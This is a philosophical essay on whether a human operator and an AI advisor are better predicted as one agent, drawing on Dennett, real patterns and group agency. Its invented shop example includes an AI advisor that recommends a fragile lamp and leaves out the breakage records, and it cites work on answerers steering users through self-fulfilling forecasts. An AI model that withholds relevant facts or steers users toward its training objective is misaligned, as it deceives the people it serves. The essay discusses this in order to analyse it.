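# Does treating a human and an AI advisor as one agent predict their behaviour better?

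## The pair, the observer and the rival predictions

Some AI systems only answer questions. A person asks, reads the answer and then decides what to do. The system is the *advisor*, the person is the *operator*, and together they are the *pair*. Because the advisor does not act, the pair's behaviour is what the operator does.

An *observer* is a third party who tries to predict that behaviour. The natural approach is to ask what the operator believes and wants. The observer could also treat the pair as one agent, with one set of beliefs and one set of goals, and ask what that agent would do. AI safety researchers have a reason to consider this second approach, because a system that only answers questions still shapes what its users do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a proposal for a deliberately non-agentic AI, makes this point and grants that one may therefore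 view even such a system as an agent that acts on the world indirectly.

In an invented example, a shop manager chooses each morning which of two products to promote. She names them to an AI model, asks which one should go in the window, reads the answer and sets up the display. She wants satisfied customers, but the model's developer trained it to raise sales. These goals usually favour the same product, since people tend to buy things they will be happy with, but they conflict when one of the products would sell quickly and then come back broken. The example is small enough that it is easy to work out what each method of prediction implies.

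### Three stances

Most of the vocabulary here comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a player could predict a chess computer's next move. In the *physical stance*, the player works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the energy of each input through the circuits to the output. This would work in principle, but nobody could do it in practice. In the *design stance*, the player assumes that the machine does what it was built to do, and follows the instructions in its program to see which move results. In the *intentional stance*, the player treats the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, works out the best move given the rules, the goal of winning and what the machine presumably knows, and expects that move. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated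 for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent could use only the intentional stance.

Each step away from predicting a system by its physics makes prediction easier but adds an assumption. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) points out that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. That method fails if the clock is pumped full of liquid helium, because the clock no longer works as designed. The intentional stance also assumes that the design is good. If a chess program has a blind spot, it will play a move that no rational player would choose, and an observer who relied on its rationality will predict the wrong move.

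*True Believers* also spells out how to use the intentional stance, step by step:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do whatever furthers those wants in the light of those beliefs.

The prediction depends mostly on what the observer thinks the system ought to believe and want. For beliefs, Dennett's rule of thumb is to assume the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. The shop manager ought to know what customers returned to her own shop last week, but she has no particular reason to know the return rates in other cities. For desires, the observer starts with the ones nearly everybody has, such as food and comfort, and adds whatever the system believes is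 a means to them. When people say what they want, the observer can attribute much more specific desires to them. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that estimate as mistakes turn up.

False beliefs need a special explanation, and one of the two that Dennett gives fits bad advice. Someone believes a false claim because he truly believes that Jones told him so, that Jones is clever and that Jones did not mean to deceive him. In our case, the AI model takes Jones's place. If the manager wrongly believes that customers will love a shoddy lamp, the observer can derive her mistake from her true beliefs that the model recommended the lamp and that its earlier recommendations turned out well.

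Dennett's boldest claim is that being a true believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". The predictions can be fairly coarse. In a typical chess position, the strategy may not single out one move, but it may still narrow the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. It does not predict a stock trader's exact orders either, though it may support great confidence that the trader will not buy utilities today.

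In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. Ten years later he discouraged the reading on which a person could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He held that observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, goes further towards realism and treats the stance's success as evidence that a system is an agent, much as good explanations are evidence for gravity, rather than as what makes it an agent. An observer of the shop can leave this open for now, because on either view someone first has to find out how well the forecasts do.

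### Four models of one decision

The observer of the shop can use four models. The *human-only model* uses only the manager's beliefs and goals to make forecasts. The *informed-human model* adds the advice she actually received. The *two-agent model* assigns the manager and the advisor separate beliefs and goals, predicts what the advisor will recommend, and then predicts how the manager will respond. The *composite model* assigns the pair a single set of beliefs and goals.

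There is more than one way to build that single set. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of Dennett's idea, starts from the position that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. Two interpretations stand out for an advisor and a human operator. One combines the operator's goals with the advisor's information, so the pair wants satisfied customers and knows everything the advisor knows. The other gives the pair the advisor's objective, so the pair wants sales.

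Three mornings are enough to separate most of these. Suppose that the manager generally trusts the model but trusts her own returns counter more.

On Monday she has to choose between a kettle and a toaster. Her own experience favours the toaster. The model recommends the kettle. In its records from hundreds of other shops, the kettle sells better and its buyers are more satisfied.

The choice on Tuesday is between two lamps, both new to the shop. She has handled them and mildly prefers the solid one. The model's records show that the cheap lamp sells more and breaks more. The model recommends the cheap lamp and doesn't mention the breakages.

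Wednesday's products are two fans, and their records look just like those for the lamps. The model recommends the cheap fan, but this time she has spent a week refunding customers who bought it.

| Model | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | toaster | solid lamp | solid fan |
| Informed-human | kettle | cheap lamp | solid fan |
| Two-agent | kettle | cheap lamp | solid fan |
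| Composite: her goals, the advisor's information | kettle | solid lamp | solid fan |
| Composite: the advisor's objective | kettle | cheap lamp | cheap fan |

"Better than modelling the human alone" is an ambiguous claim, because "the human alone" can mean the manager without the advice or the manager with it. On Monday, both composites predict the kettle, and the human-only model, which leaves out the advice, predicts the toaster. An observer who models only the manager but has read the answer on her screen also predicts the kettle. If the kettle goes in the window, the composites' whole gain over the human-only model therefore comes from taking account of the advice, not from treating human and machine as one agent. A composite that easily beats a forecast made without the advice may add nothing to one made with it.

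The same distinction appears in a well-known case from the philosophy of mind. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. A second Otto, identical from the skin inwards, has 51st Street in his notebook and walks there instead. A forecaster who ignored the notebooks would make the same prediction for both men. One who included them could describe the first Otto in two ways. Either he believes the museum is on 53rd Street, with the notebook counted as part of his memory, or he believes the museum is at the address in his notebook, and the notebook has 53rd Street. Both descriptions predict the same street. Clark and Chalmers reject the second as "one step too many", because the same extra step would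 appear in every explanation of what Otto does.

The composite that joins the manager's goals to the advisor's information is like Otto and his notebook, with the advisor in the notebook's place. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator could hold some of a person's beliefs. They look for constant use, easy access and automatic endorsement of what the source supplies. They also note that Otto consciously endorsed each notebook entry at some earlier time, but they call the importance of this feature arguable. Fresh advice lacks it, because the manager has not seen the advice before.

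A more serious difference, which shows on Tuesday, is that Otto's notebook has no stake in where he walks, whereas the shop's model has information that would serve the manager's goal but gives her an answer that serves a different one. If we credit the composite with all the model's information, we wrongly predict that it will favour the solid lamp. This form of the composite needs an advisor that passes on what matters to the operator, not just one the operator can consult.

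### Taking the advisor's objective as the goal

The other composite predicts Tuesday correctly but not Wednesday, because it works as long as the manager does what the model recommends and fails when she has her own reasons to refuse. It also assumes that an advisor trained to raise sales will give answers that raise sales. This is a design-stance assumption, and it can be wrong because training can fail to produce the intended behaviour, just as an alarm clock can break.

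A system whose objective is to answer correctly may still gain from steering its users. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) analyses a question-answerer that is rewarded when its answer proves correct, and finds that in the standard set-up it has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world, for instance through a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the shop, the model might forecast that the kettle will outsell the toaster, which would lead the manager to promote the kettle and so make the forecast come true. One remedy in the paper is to alternate at random between showing people the answer without rewarding it and rewarding the answer without showing it to anyone.

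*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a design that aims to remove the incentive itself. The component that answers is supposed to be indifferent to the consequences of its answers, and any goals are either written in openly audited code or held by the humans. If that works, the advisor has no objective about the world that an observer could ascribe to the pair. The design rules out training the answering component on downstream feedback, because that would again push it towards answers with particular consequences. The shop's model is trained on sales figures, which are downstream feedback, so it doesn't have this protection.

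### The strongest rival

In the table, the two-agent model matches the informed-human model on every morning. The observer can make the two-agent forecast the evening before if they know roughly what the advisor's records contain and what it aims at, while the informed-human forecast has to wait until the advice is on the screen. To make an informed-human forecast without seeing the advice, the observer has to guess it, and a sensible guess would draw on the advisor's information and aims, so the observer would already be using the two-agent model.

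The two-agent model is therefore the baseline for judging the composite. Some version of it can also match any forecast that either composite makes. If the advisor tells the manager everything relevant to her goal, the two-agent model makes the same forecasts as the composite with her goals and the advisor's information. If the manager always complies, it makes the same forecasts as the composite with the advisor's objective.

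Rupert, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, makes a similar point against the idea that companies have minds. When Microsoft hires Sally, the thoughts and actions of the people in human resources and on the hiring committee already account for her job offer and her office key. An extra mental state belonging to Microsoft as a whole would be unnecessary. Rupert is arguing about what exists, not what predicts well, but the challenge also applies to prediction. If separate sets of beliefs and goals for the human and the AI already yield the right forecast, merging them needs some other justification.

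Treating the pair as one agent might save effort. In *Group minds and explanatory simplicity*, Sprevak and Statham (2015) reply to Rupert that individual-level descriptions are not always simpler. To explain at that level how a fact on a hard drive affects a company's conduct, one has to describe an employee finding it, reading it, accepting it and passing it on. At the group level, one need only say that the company retrieved something from memory. They compare this with Otto and his notebook.

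An observer using a two-agent model has to estimate the manager's goals, the advisor's goals, what each of them knows, and how far the manager trusts the advisor's answers. With only twenty mornings on record, an observer who estimates one goal for the pair may well predict better, even if the two-agent model is closer to the truth. The *predictive payoff* of a model is its gain in accuracy over another model, weighed against the effort of using it. The composite's best chance of beating the two-agent model comes from taking less effort to use and needing less data.

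### What a fair comparison needs

The forecasters have to predict the same behaviour at the same level of detail. "Something that sells well" is easier to predict than "the cheap lamp", and a composite should get no credit for hitting the easier target. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) offers a formal precedent. It describes a system either as a device, by stating directly which output follows which input, or as an agent, by stating what function it optimises. Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities on evidence, then gives the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone. The paper illustrates this with the paths of an object moving around a toy grid. Both descriptions are tested against the same path, and the observer of the shop likewise needs to test every forecast against the same description of the window display.

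The forecasters also need the same information. Dennett imagines a prediction contest that deliberately breaks this rule. A human overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone with her husband, who is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian with a perfect command of physics makes the same prediction, but only after calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away. The contest is an excellent demonstration of how much the intentional stance achieves with very little, but it would be a poor way to rank two methods on accuracy because one contestant has much more information.

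The same thing can easily happen in the shop by accident. Suppose the observer with the composite model knows the advisor's training objective and the observer with the human-only model doesn't. A win for the composite would then mainly show that knowing the objective helps. Both observers should get the same file, and each model should determine how its observer uses it. The file's contents then largely determine how much the composite model can improve the forecast. If the file contains this morning's advice, the informed-human forecast will be hard to improve on. If it contains only past displays and the training objective, a model that describes the advisor has far more room to do better.

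Finally, the models must be tested on cases that nobody used to build them. Dennett illustrates why with the lectern he was speaking from. One can describe it as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but whoever describes it this way already knows what it will do and chooses its beliefs and desires to fit. An observer with a month of window displays can do the same with the manager and her model, since some goal will fit any finite record if the observer is free to make the goal complicated enough.

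Holding back some of the mornings as a test only partly guards against this. If the best-selling product was also the most satisfying one on every morning of the month, the two composites will pass the test equally well, and the observer won't learn which to trust on a day like Tuesday. The observer therefore also needs new kinds of cases, in which the best-selling product isn't the most satisfying one, the manager learns something the model has left out, or the developer retrains the model towards another objective.

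## When a pattern in behaviour counts as real

An observer can fit some goal to any record of behaviour, and Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a way to limit this. On his account, data contain a real pattern if someone can describe them more briefly than by listing them. The description must include any goal the observer invents, and a goal contrived to fit every display takes about as long to state as the displays themselves.

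Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity in response to philosophers who generally assumed that beliefs either exist outright or are a mistake. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, but it still helps people work out how bodies move. A goal that an observer ascribes to an operator and an advisor together could have the same status. Nobody would need to find it in the operator's head or the advisor's software, as long as it made the pair's behaviour easier to describe and predict.

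### A bar code with noise

The argument starts with six pictures, called *frames*, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, which produces five black squares with gaps between them. Dennett calls this pattern *bar code*. The program also added random noise, and the reprint edited by Bedau and Humphreys gives the noise ratios as 25% for frames A and C, 10% for B, 1% for D, 33% for E and 50% for F. The squares in D are almost perfect, while F looks like static even though the same program made it.

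Suppose someone has to send one of these frames to a friend. The sender can describe it dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, one for each dot. This *bit map* works for any picture. The sender can also write "bar code, with the following exceptions" and list the dots that came out wrong. For D this is far shorter. F has so many exceptions that listing them saves nothing, and mentioning the bar code makes the description slightly longer than the bit map. Bar code is therefore a real pattern in D but not in F. A pattern is real if a shorter description exists, even if nobody has discovered it.

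Dennett doesn't work out the lengths, so the following calculation is an addition to his argument. If each dot has an independent chance *p* of coming out the wrong colour, the best possible code for the exceptions needs on average

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)] bits.

| Noise | Bits for the exceptions | Saving over the bit map |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
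| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

The description must also include the pattern itself, which adds little length for a pattern as simple as bar code. The reduction in length shrinks quickly as noise rises. For example, a pattern that gets three dots in four right shortens the description by less than a fifth.

Giving each frame a name and sending just the letter F doesn't shorten the description. Dennett points out that the naming system has to cover every possible frame of 900 dots, and the names in such a system run to 900 bits. The same reasoning applies to the observer who says that the shop manager and her AI model wanted exactly the thirty displays that appeared in the window. With two products to choose from each morning, specifying that goal takes thirty bits, as many as simply listing the displays.

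### Two bettors who both get rich

Two people can find different patterns in the same data and both be right. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern with a lot of noise, such as the bar code in frame E, and sets his odds to allow for frequent mistakes. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and his more complicated pattern fails only 5% of the time. Both beat chance and get rich. Brown tells Jones that the simple pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that his own predictions take so much less work that he can place more bets and earn at least as much.

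By the formula above, Jones needs 823 bits for his exceptions and Brown needs 258. Brown's description of a frame is therefore shorter unless his pattern takes about 565 bits more to state than Jones's. But Dennett thinks the choice of pattern also depends on how quickly someone can spot it, how dangerous mistakes are and how much effort is available for calculation. Engineers make this kind of trade-off when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

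Two observers of the shop could be in the same position. One says that the manager wants satisfied customers and that the model's influence is noise that sometimes pushes her off course. The other says that the pair wants sales and that the mornings when she overrules the model are noise. Products that satisfy customers usually sell well too, so both observers can predict better than chance, and by the compression criterion both have found a real pattern. The pair's sales goal can therefore be a real pattern without predicting better than the manager's own goals.

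For that comparison, the observer has to add up the full length of each description. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, measures this as *total description length*, the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to recover the data from it. His toy example is the string 0110111001101110. "Repeat 01 eight times" takes two bits to state and gets ten digits wrong, which at one bit per mistake makes a total of twelve. "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes eight bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of ten. Copying out the string takes sixteen. He doesn't list "Repeat 01101110 twice", which also takes eight bits but gets no digits wrong. The method can only rank models that someone has thought of, so a composite model could come out best in the shop only because nobody proposed a two-agent model.

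In an invented example, the manager picks one of two products to display each morning, so a plain list of the choices takes one bit a day. The description "The pair displays whatever sells best" is right on 90% of mornings, and recording the exceptions takes 0.47 bits a day. Adding the clause "unless she has been refunding it" makes the description right on 97% of mornings and reduces the exceptions to 0.19 bits a day. If the clause takes 20 bits to state, it saves more bits than it adds after 73 mornings. An observer with 20 mornings on record should therefore leave it out, while one with 200 should include it, even though the manager behaves the same way in both cases. This is why the composite has an advantage when data are scarce.

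### Two readings of Ella

Jones and Brown next each work out a set of beliefs and desires for a person, Ella, and their readings mostly agree. In one of Dennett's cases, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones doesn't. If she does, Jones can put his failure down to noise, even though Brown seems to have understood her and Jones seems not to have. Brown did the same with his own failures, for instance over whether she would order steak or lobster. Over the long run the two readings may do equally well, with each proving right in some of the cases where they differ. Dennett holds that there may then be no further fact about which one describes her real beliefs.

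This indeterminacy goes beyond the harmless kind that the philosopher Donald Davidson had in mind when he compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. The two scales describe the same temperature in different numbers, whereas Jones and Brown place different bets. Even so, some interpretations are wrong. An interpretation of Ella is wrong if someone can defend it only by claiming that she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and then has to invent a further fantasy to explain that.

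The argument requires that the wins and losses contain no pattern that either observer could use to improve his interpretation. The shop doesn't meet this condition. The observer who ascribes a sales goal to the pair wins on Tuesday but loses on Wednesday, after the manager's week of refunds. We can predict who will win from the manager's own experience of the product. Once both observers add that experience to their accounts, they will make the same forecasts as the two-agent model. The pair's goal would be indeterminate in Dennett's sense only if nothing in the file helped to predict when the manager overrules the AI.

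The cases also differ in the kind of detail that separates the forecasts. A close look at Ella in her last moments would favour Brown, but Dennett says that an observer who went into such detail any earlier would have given up the intentional stance for a lower-level description. In the shop, the detail may be a recommendation on a screen, which an observer can read while still describing behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals. So if the recommendation is in the file, the observer can't dismiss a mistake about its effect as noise.

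### What a perfect physicist would miss

The Martian physicist in Dennett's prediction contest comes from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. If such Martians could predict the Dow Jones closing figure days ahead by following particles, without treating any broker as wanting anything, then perhaps people would count as believers only for observers who can't do the physics. Dennett replies in *True Believers*, in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, that the Martians would still miss something objective. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone, but they don't see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, agrees that beings with complete atom-by-atom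 predictions could still lack part of the explanation.

*Real Patterns* illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one rule about their neighbours. Anyone who applies the rule can predict every cell perfectly. Some groups of five cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid, and other groups, called eaters, can destroy gliders in four steps. A player who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can make predictions without computing every cell. These predictions are reliable only if nothing gets in the way, because stray debris can break a glider.

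The composite model saves effort in the same way, with the same proviso. To find out which details matter, the observer can ask, as with the 500 shares, which changes would leave the result the same. The cheap lamp would still be in the window on Tuesday if the recommendation came by telephone or an assistant set up the display, so the observer can ignore those details. But if a manager who had never refunded a fan took over on Wednesday, the cheap fan would go in the window instead of the solid one. The description therefore needs to include the manager's experience, which a composite containing only the advisor's objective leaves out.

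### Does the goal have to be somewhere?

Jerry Fodor, who argued that people think in an inner language, required more than a short description for a pattern to count as real. As Dennett presents him, he held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we dimly see in behaviour also exists, more cleanly, in structures in the brain. The bar-code frames fit this view, since the program that made them contains a perfect bar code and adds the noise afterwards. By Fodor's standard, the pair has a goal only if something in the pair encodes it. The manager's brain may encode her wish for satisfied customers and the model may encode something about sales, but those goals belong to the manager and the model separately, and it's hard to see where a goal of the pair itself would be encoded.

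Dennett answers with another set of frames. He began with black dots scattered around five centres, with no sharp edges. A simple program then picked vertical strips at random, each three dots high, and turned every dot in a strip to the strip's majority colour. After enough rounds, something very like bar code appeared, although nobody had put it there. He thinks it can be rational to describe these frames as bar code even when one has good evidence of how they arose. By the same reasoning, an observer could treat a sales goal as a joint goal even if nothing in the shop encodes it that way.

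However, the two processes make different mistakes. Dennett points out that the majority-vote program is more likely to put an edge one dot out of place. So even if a goal needs no inner structure to count as a real pattern, an observer who knows how the pattern arises can better predict where it will fail. In the shop, this observer would know that the model aims at sales and that the manager trusts her returns counter more.

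Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts most of Dennett's approach but adds a *unity condition*, which says that we may explain behaviour by beliefs and wants only if doing so brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A single link between stimulus and movement explains everything it does, so a desire for food adds nothing to the explanation. Another animal runs, swims, climbs or kills in response to various smells and sounds. If those occasions are united only by the fact that each offered some way to get food, or closely resembled occasions that did, then a desire for food explains what no single link could.

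This is a problem for the composite that takes over the advisor's objective, because it predicts best when the manager does whatever the model recommends. In that case one rule, that she puts the recommended product in the window, covers everything she contributes. Any variety that needs unifying is in the model's recommendations, so the unity condition may justify ascribing a sales goal to the model, but it gives no reason to ascribe one to the pair instead. For that, she would have to contribute some variety of her own. Suppose the recommended kettle runs out and, without further advice, she orders more by courier, puts up a poster and takes deposits. A sales goal covers those actions better than a rule that she follows recommendations, which doesn't cover them at all. Even so, the observer would need to check that she hasn't simply started to want sales herself.

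Bennett also asks what justifies extending a unified pattern to new cases, such as expecting an animal to dig for food because it has run, swum and climbed to get it. He gives two possible grounds: evolution kept the mechanisms that made the animal's ancestors good at getting food, or the animal itself learns from experience which actions bring food. The model's training on sales figures could count as learning, but it shaped only the model, not the manager. The case for treating the two as one agent would be stronger if a chain of shops kept only the pairs of manager and model that sold well. We would then have a reason to expect the surviving pairs to find new ways to sell.

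### How much interpretation a pattern needs

In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), the philosopher of science Tyler Millhouse accepts that data are compressible if and only if they contain a pattern. But he argues that the practice of data science complicates Dennett's next step of treating a high-level model as a compressed version of a system's detailed behaviour.

*Really Real Patterns* (2021) proposes that the more complex an interpretation we need to find a pattern in a system, the less real the pattern is likely to be, as the Santa Fe Institute explains it. In the formal version, a short program has to be able to compute the interpretation. The warning example is a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and obtained a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives.

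In the shop, the interpretation consists of the rules that translate receipts, recommendations and displays into what the pair believes and wants. A sales goal needs little translation because the till records sales. The composite that combines the manager's goals with the advisor's information is harder to specify, because the observer needs a rule for what the pair knows. If the observer assumes the pair knows everything in the model's records, the composite's prediction about Tuesday's lamp is wrong. If the observer assumes the pair knows only what the manager has seen or the model has told her, the prediction is right, but it's the same as the informed-human forecast. The observer could defend the composite by changing the rule from one morning to the next, but that would add the kind of complexity Millhouse distrusts.

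### If every pattern is real

In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) argues that no criterion can separate real patterns from bogus ones, because any data set equals any pattern one chooses plus a remainder. Scientists routinely pick out different patterns in the same data. In measurements of sea height, oceanographers find an ellipsoid due to the earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, and smaller local differences due to tides, currents and other causes. Someone who studies one of these patterns can treat the rest as noise.

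McAllister thinks we can't use compression to identify which patterns have causes in the world, because how well a pattern compresses the data depends on what else is in them. The pattern produced by a genuine cause may give the shortest description in one experiment, but a bogus pattern may give the shortest one in the next, if different disturbances accompany the same cause. He considers prediction no better as a test, because a pattern that fits new data badly is still present in them with more noise, and any limit on acceptable noise would be arbitrary. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

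Some critics invent perverse patterns to challenge the bare definition of a pattern. Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, replies that they expect too much of the definition, which isn't meant to rule particular examples in or out. But if McAllister is right, every goal that anyone could ascribe to the pair is real, so calling a goal real doesn't help the observer predict tomorrow's window display. Patterns still differ enormously in how much they shorten a description of the data. In any fixed coding system, fewer than one in a thousand of all possible 900-dot frames can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are too few short descriptions. Suppose a goal fits the displays with 10% noise in March and 40% in April. McAllister would say that we have only revised our estimate of the noise, but that estimate is what matters to a forecaster.

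James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to limit the number of real patterns by ruling that a pattern isn't real if another real pattern supports the same predictions more economically. McAllister objects that this would leave at most one real pattern in any set of data, and that they give no reason to think the world is like that. Their rule also seems odd when applied to the shop. The simple sales goal would be real after 20 mornings, but a more complicated pattern would replace it after 200, even though neither the manager nor the model had changed. It seems better to let the observer change how they model the behaviour as the record grows, without drawing conclusions about what exists.

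Ladyman's *Patterns All The Way Up* suggests a more useful check. In science, a real object shows up in more than one kind of data. The last doubters accepted atoms when different methods gave matching counts. By contrast, the gliders in the Game of Life appear only in the grid. If the pair pursues sales, that goal should help to predict the manager's stock orders, her price tags and what she says to a customer who asks whether the cheap lamp will last. If she warns customers off the lamp, the pattern holds for the shop window but not for what she tells customers.

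## Whether a pair can hold beliefs and goals

People often talk as if companies, courts and governments had beliefs and goals of their own, and some philosophers think they literally do. If a company can want something, perhaps an operator and her AI advisor can too, as a pair. But most arguments for this view concern groups with many human members, and one of the best known fails for a group of two.

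### Interpreting from the outside

Davidson asked how someone could understand a speaker while knowing nothing in advance about the speaker's language or beliefs. He called this task *radical interpretation*. The interpreter may notice that the speaker accepts a certain sentence whenever it rains. But whether the speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes, so the interpreter can't work out one before the other. Davidson's solution was to assume that the speaker is mostly right and consistent, and to look for meanings and beliefs that fit this assumption.

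*Organizations as true believers* (Tollefsen, 2002) applies interpretivism to organisations. This is the view that anything whose behaviour we can successfully interpret in terms of beliefs and goals really has them. Ford is one of the paper's examples. As *Two theories of group agency* (Strohmaier, 2019) explains it, an observer can predict how the company will respond to a rise in petrol prices while ignoring what individual managers do.

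However, some predictive success is easy. Strohmaier points out that one can roughly predict humanity's behaviour by supposing that it intends to warm the planet. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011), which relies on Dennett's intentional stance, excludes such cases by requiring rationality. A group's attitudes must follow the facts and fit together, and its actions must follow from its attitudes. Humanity fails this test because it also closes coal plants. Tollefsen adds Davidson's requirement that an agent use language we can interpret.

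An operator and an advisor could have trouble meeting the language requirement as a pair. If someone asks both whether a patient's test was positive, they may give different answers, and it isn't obvious which answer is the pair's. The pair needs some arrangement to settle this, such as a shared record in which only one of them enters the result.

### Looking inside

*Functionalists* think a belief is an internal state with the right causes and effects. For example, evidence of rain produces the belief that it is raining, and that belief, together with a wish to stay dry, makes someone take an umbrella. On this view, a group has beliefs only if it has internal states with these kinds of causes and effects, so successfully predicting its behaviour is not enough to show that it has beliefs.

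Strohmaier defends functionalism with a story about two university committees that have the same five members. The teaching committee decides to hide alarm clocks around the department to disrupt lectures. Outsiders can't tell which committee is responsible, but the members know because they were at the meeting. An interpretivist can reply that the committee would admit it if asked. Strohmaier then changes the story so that each committee forms an intention to dissolve itself, though a different coin toss would have made each dissolve the other. Both committees dissolve at the same time, so neither is left to ask.

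Someone forecasting the next disrupted lecture doesn't need to know which committee had the idea, although a record of the meeting would be very useful. Strohmaier suggests that a member's action counts as the group's outward behaviour only if it engages with something outside the group. By that standard, what the advisor tells the operator is part of the pair's inner workings, so a strict interpretivist can't use it to ascribe beliefs to the pair. *Explaining collective agency* (2025), however, argues that people who interpret organisations should look inside them, with the members' own beliefs and intentions as their main evidence.

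In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List counts successful interpretation only as evidence of agency. To be an agent, he argues, something must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. The pair can act, because the operator can. It's harder to show that the pair has beliefs and goals of its own, since an observer can usually trace each one to either the operator or the advisor.

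### Why the voting argument needs a third member

The best-known attempt to show that a group's views can differ from its members' views uses majority voting. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* gives the example of three judges deciding whether to order a retrial. They must order one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
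|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The court votes for a retrial while rejecting both of the possible grounds for one. It can be consistent by voting only on the grounds and letting the verdict follow, but then it refuses a retrial that two of its three members favour. In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit conclude from problems like this that a rational group's judgement on a proposition can't always be a function of its members' views on that proposition. The court's verdict would still depend on the judges, but through their votes on the grounds.

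This argument doesn't apply to a group of two. A majority of two is both of them, and whatever two consistent people both believe is consistent, because each of them already believes all of it. Without judge C, A and B agree on the retrial and disagree about each ground. They share the belief that at least one ground holds, but have no joint view on which one. The contradiction would return if the court counted a tie as a rejection, but then the tie rule would cause it. Our advisor also doesn't have a vote. The operator decides what to do, so any difference between the pair's judgement and hers must come from the way they share the work.

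### A patient neither would treat

Suppose a clinic gives a drug only to eligible patients who test positive. A doctor is the operator and an AI model is the advisor. Under the clinic's rules, the doctor decides whether a patient is eligible and the model decides whether the test is positive, though each has an opinion on both questions.

The doctor thinks that a patient called Omar is eligible but that his test is negative. The model classes Omar as ineligible but his test as positive.

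| | Eligible? | Test positive? | Treat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | Yes | No | No |
| Model alone | No | Yes | No |
| Pair, with the work divided | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Omar gets the drug, although neither the doctor nor the model would have given it to him alone.

With the next patient, Felix, the doctor and the model swap opinions. The doctor thinks Felix is ineligible and his test is positive, while the model classes him as eligible and his test as negative. Both again oppose treatment, but this time the pair doesn't treat. The opinions about treatment are the same for both men but the outcomes differ, so nobody could predict both outcomes from those opinions alone. This is List and Pettit's conclusion applied to a group of two that divides the work instead of voting.

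The example is also a problem for the simple summative account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* calls it, on which a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. On that account, the pair gives Omar the drug despite believing that he shouldn't have it.

If the model's answer persuades the doctor, she now believes that Omar is eligible and that his test is positive. She then treats him for her own reasons, and the pair has no relevant belief that she lacks. The example works only if she still privately thinks the test is negative and goes along with the model because reading tests is its job. Philosophers often call this *acceptance* rather than belief. A doctor could plausibly do this with a borderline result, but it would be strange to do it every day with a model she thought was usually wrong.

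### Is the pair's judgement redundant?

Rupert thinks that the employees' own thoughts already explain what Microsoft does, and he would explain this case the same way. The doctor believes that Omar is eligible, wants to follow the clinic's rules, knows that they leave the test to the model, and can see the word "positive" on her screen. That explains why she gives him the drug. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig similarly analyses talk about what groups do as talk about what their members do.

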